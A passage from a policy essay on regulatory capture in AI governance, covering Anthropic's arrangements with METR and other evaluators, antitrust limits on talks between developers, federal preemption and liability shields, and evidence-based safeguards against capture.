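The terms of access matter too. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain material, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic предоставила METR доступ уровня сотрудников*. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need the company's permission to publish.

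These are good terms, but Anthropic chose them and can end them. Gyges stresses that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. thezvi questions whether evaluators have the full access they were promised, which points to the same weakness. A statute could fix this by guaranteeing access and letting a public agency, rather than the developer, choose the evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, less than 1% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could survive losing the contract, but the managers responsible for it might still feel pressure to keep it. This is a more conventional conflict of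 interest than METR's, which comes from awkward friendships.

### Talks between competitors

Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". According to The American Conservative, each company spends heavily on training because its competitors do, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear that anyone would overtake them. If two developers each planned a $10 billion training run only because the other did, an agreement to skip it would save each $10 billion, whether or not the new models would have been dangerous.

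Cartels often fail because members secretly cheat, and outside inspectors could solve that problem. The American Conservative compares Amodei's evaluators to the published railway rates that once stopped American railways from undercutting one another with secret discounts. An evaluator that confirms a company has kept to a safety commitment also assures its rivals that the company has not raced ahead. Companies in the two-developer game need this assurance to trust each other, so the same inspections could support a useful agreement or a harmful one.

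Amodei argues that American companies need to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that the government should "mediate or at least enable these discussions" for antitrust reasons, as Townhall quotes him. He said he wanted a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is much broader than permission to share test results.

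The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other cooperation, including product standards. Each developer can therefore slow down on its own, publish what it learns and, with care, share information about accidents. Developers can also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competitors, because the Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in a 1961 case about railways and trucking companies.

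An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier legally, even if the companies sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, so companies cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An official's presence would not necessarily protect them either. In 1940 the court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

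A narrow exemption would therefore have to come from Congress and distinguish between kinds of conversation. One possible version would look like this:

| What the companies discuss | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Accidents, security flaws and ways around safeguards | Exempt |
| Test methods and safety results | Exempt, with a public summary |
| A shared minimum test before release | Exempt only after a public agency approves it and other developers can object |
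| Waiting periods and limits on training | Companies may advise the agency, but only the agency may decide |
| Prices, customers, wages and commercial release plans | Not exempt |

An official would attend each meeting and keep a record, smaller developers could take part, and the exemption would expire unless Congress renewed it. The first row has a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let competitors exchange information about cyber threats but did not permit them to fix prices or divide markets.

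If the agency sets the waiting period, companies don't need to agree on one. Each just has to obey the law. Leaving the decision to the agency also protects a developer that was not invited to the talks, because it can challenge the agency's decision in court.

Thomas suggests a quicker route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and the agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them. Thomas expects the first participants to gain an advantage in setting norms that would probably last. He offers this as an incentive to join, but it could also entrench capture.

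### Preemption and liability shields

Federal preemption stops states from making their own rules on the same matter, and a liability shield limits when victims can sue. Either can benefit a leading developer more than a barrier to entry would, even though neither keeps competitors out of the market.

Suppose a hypothetical company has $50 billion in annual revenue and a 20% profit margin. A barrier that keeps out a challenger that would have taken 1% of its sales saves it $100 million in profit a year. A liability shield that removes a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion court award saves it an average of $200 million a year. The barrier would be worth more than the shield if the challenger could take 10% of sales. But the shield benefits the company whether or not any rival leaves the market, and it benefits every leading developer, so they can lobby for it together. The people who would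 lose from it don't yet know who they are, because the accident hasn't happened.

Preemption also makes it easier for an industry to weaken rules through capture, since it needs to influence only one regulator. The FRONTIER Act would permanently override state laws on the matters it covers and leave enforcement to a single official in the Commerce Department. After a first look at the bill, thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that nobody could enforce the rules if that official were uninterested or unprepared.

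There is a reasonable case for some preemption, because a company that has to follow 50 state laws pays many fixed compliance costs, which are hardest on small firms. The Washington Examiner notes that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it two years later, so companies had to prepare for one set of rules and then another. Congress could address this concern by overriding only state rules that duplicate a federal duty already in force, and by ending the override if the federal agency stopped enforcing that duty.

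In September, Amodei's opponents noticed that his essay did not mention product liability. Townhall argued that Anthropic could easily afford audits but that liability would hurt it. Sacks suspected that the companies wanted an approval process to replace liability.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects that trade. He writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies", as quoted by thezvi, but adds that liability alone would not ensure safety. He also wants federal law mainly to set a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas".

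This answers the criticism of the September essay fairly directly, but "most areas" still allows some preemption, and Anthropic's October draft could have blocked stronger state laws. Amodei also wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, a less demanding standard than paying for any harm their products cause. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, so a weak mandate could still help a developer defend itself.

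Without a clear statement from Congress, approval can even protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many injury claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it applied a differently worded law and let a patient sue over a drug whose label the same federal agency had approved. A bill that gave an agency power to approve AI models would therefore need to state that approval does not prevent lawsuits.

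### Safeguards for any of the designs

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, and *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, reject the idea that capture is inevitable. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree and look for evidence that an industry deliberately moved a policy away from the public interest. The evidence for the safeguards that follow from this work is very uneven.

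Independent funding has the best evidence behind it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the funding alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring whether a model might deceive its users. Still, any of the three AI designs could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund.

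Ayres and Braithwaite's main proposal is to give a public-interest group a seat in negotiations and the same information and right to sue as the regulator. Since an industry could capture the group as well, other groups must be able to compete for its role. David Weil (1991) found that American workplaces with unions received more safety inspections and larger penalties, which suggests that an organised third party makes enforcement stricter. Inviting public comment is a much weaker safeguard. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies changed them to suit businesses but not other commenters. An AI safety group would need security clearance to see the most sensitive results and money for its own experts.

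The evidence on job-switching is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from law firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defended companies had generally been tougher in their enforcement cases, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. A long ban on joining the industry could also deter recruits who might earn $1 million elsewhere. Requiring evaluators to take a year's paid break before joining a company they had assessed would deter fewer recruits and still remove the most immediate temptation.

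Published reasons help because they give outsiders something to challenge. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found the government's explanation inadequate. The case shows that a duty to explain can counter capture that weakens rules, though one case can't show how often it does. An AI regulator could publish its reasoning without publishing instructions for a dangerous test.

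Decision deadlines protect newcomers from indefinite delays, but they can also lower standards. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a legal deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although officials at the drug agency disputed the data. The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the date itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators hadn't finished testing it. Under such a rule, an industry could avoid full testing by keeping the agency short of staff. A missed deadline could instead allow release to a limited number of customers while testing continued, though that would not work for open weights.

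Expiry dates force legislators to review rules that may have outlived their purpose, which should help with AI, where a compute threshold goes out of date within a few years. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general law imposing expiry dates, and dozens of states copied it, but many later suspended or repealed their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and ended few programmes. Expiry also gives an industry a scheduled chance to block the renewal of a rule that works. Letting the threshold and any antitrust exemption expire is safer than letting the safety duties lapse.

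In a competition review, an agency outside the regulator checks whether a rule restricts competition more than its purpose requires. Australia's governments examined about 1,800 laws this way from the mid-1990s and removed many restrictions. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that the wider reforms of infrastructure industries in that period raised national output by about 2.5%, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the reviews. For AI, the Federal Trade Commission could do the reviewing. Each year it could count how many developers had entered the market, compare how long large and small ones waited for approval, and publish any case in which a company left because of the rules.
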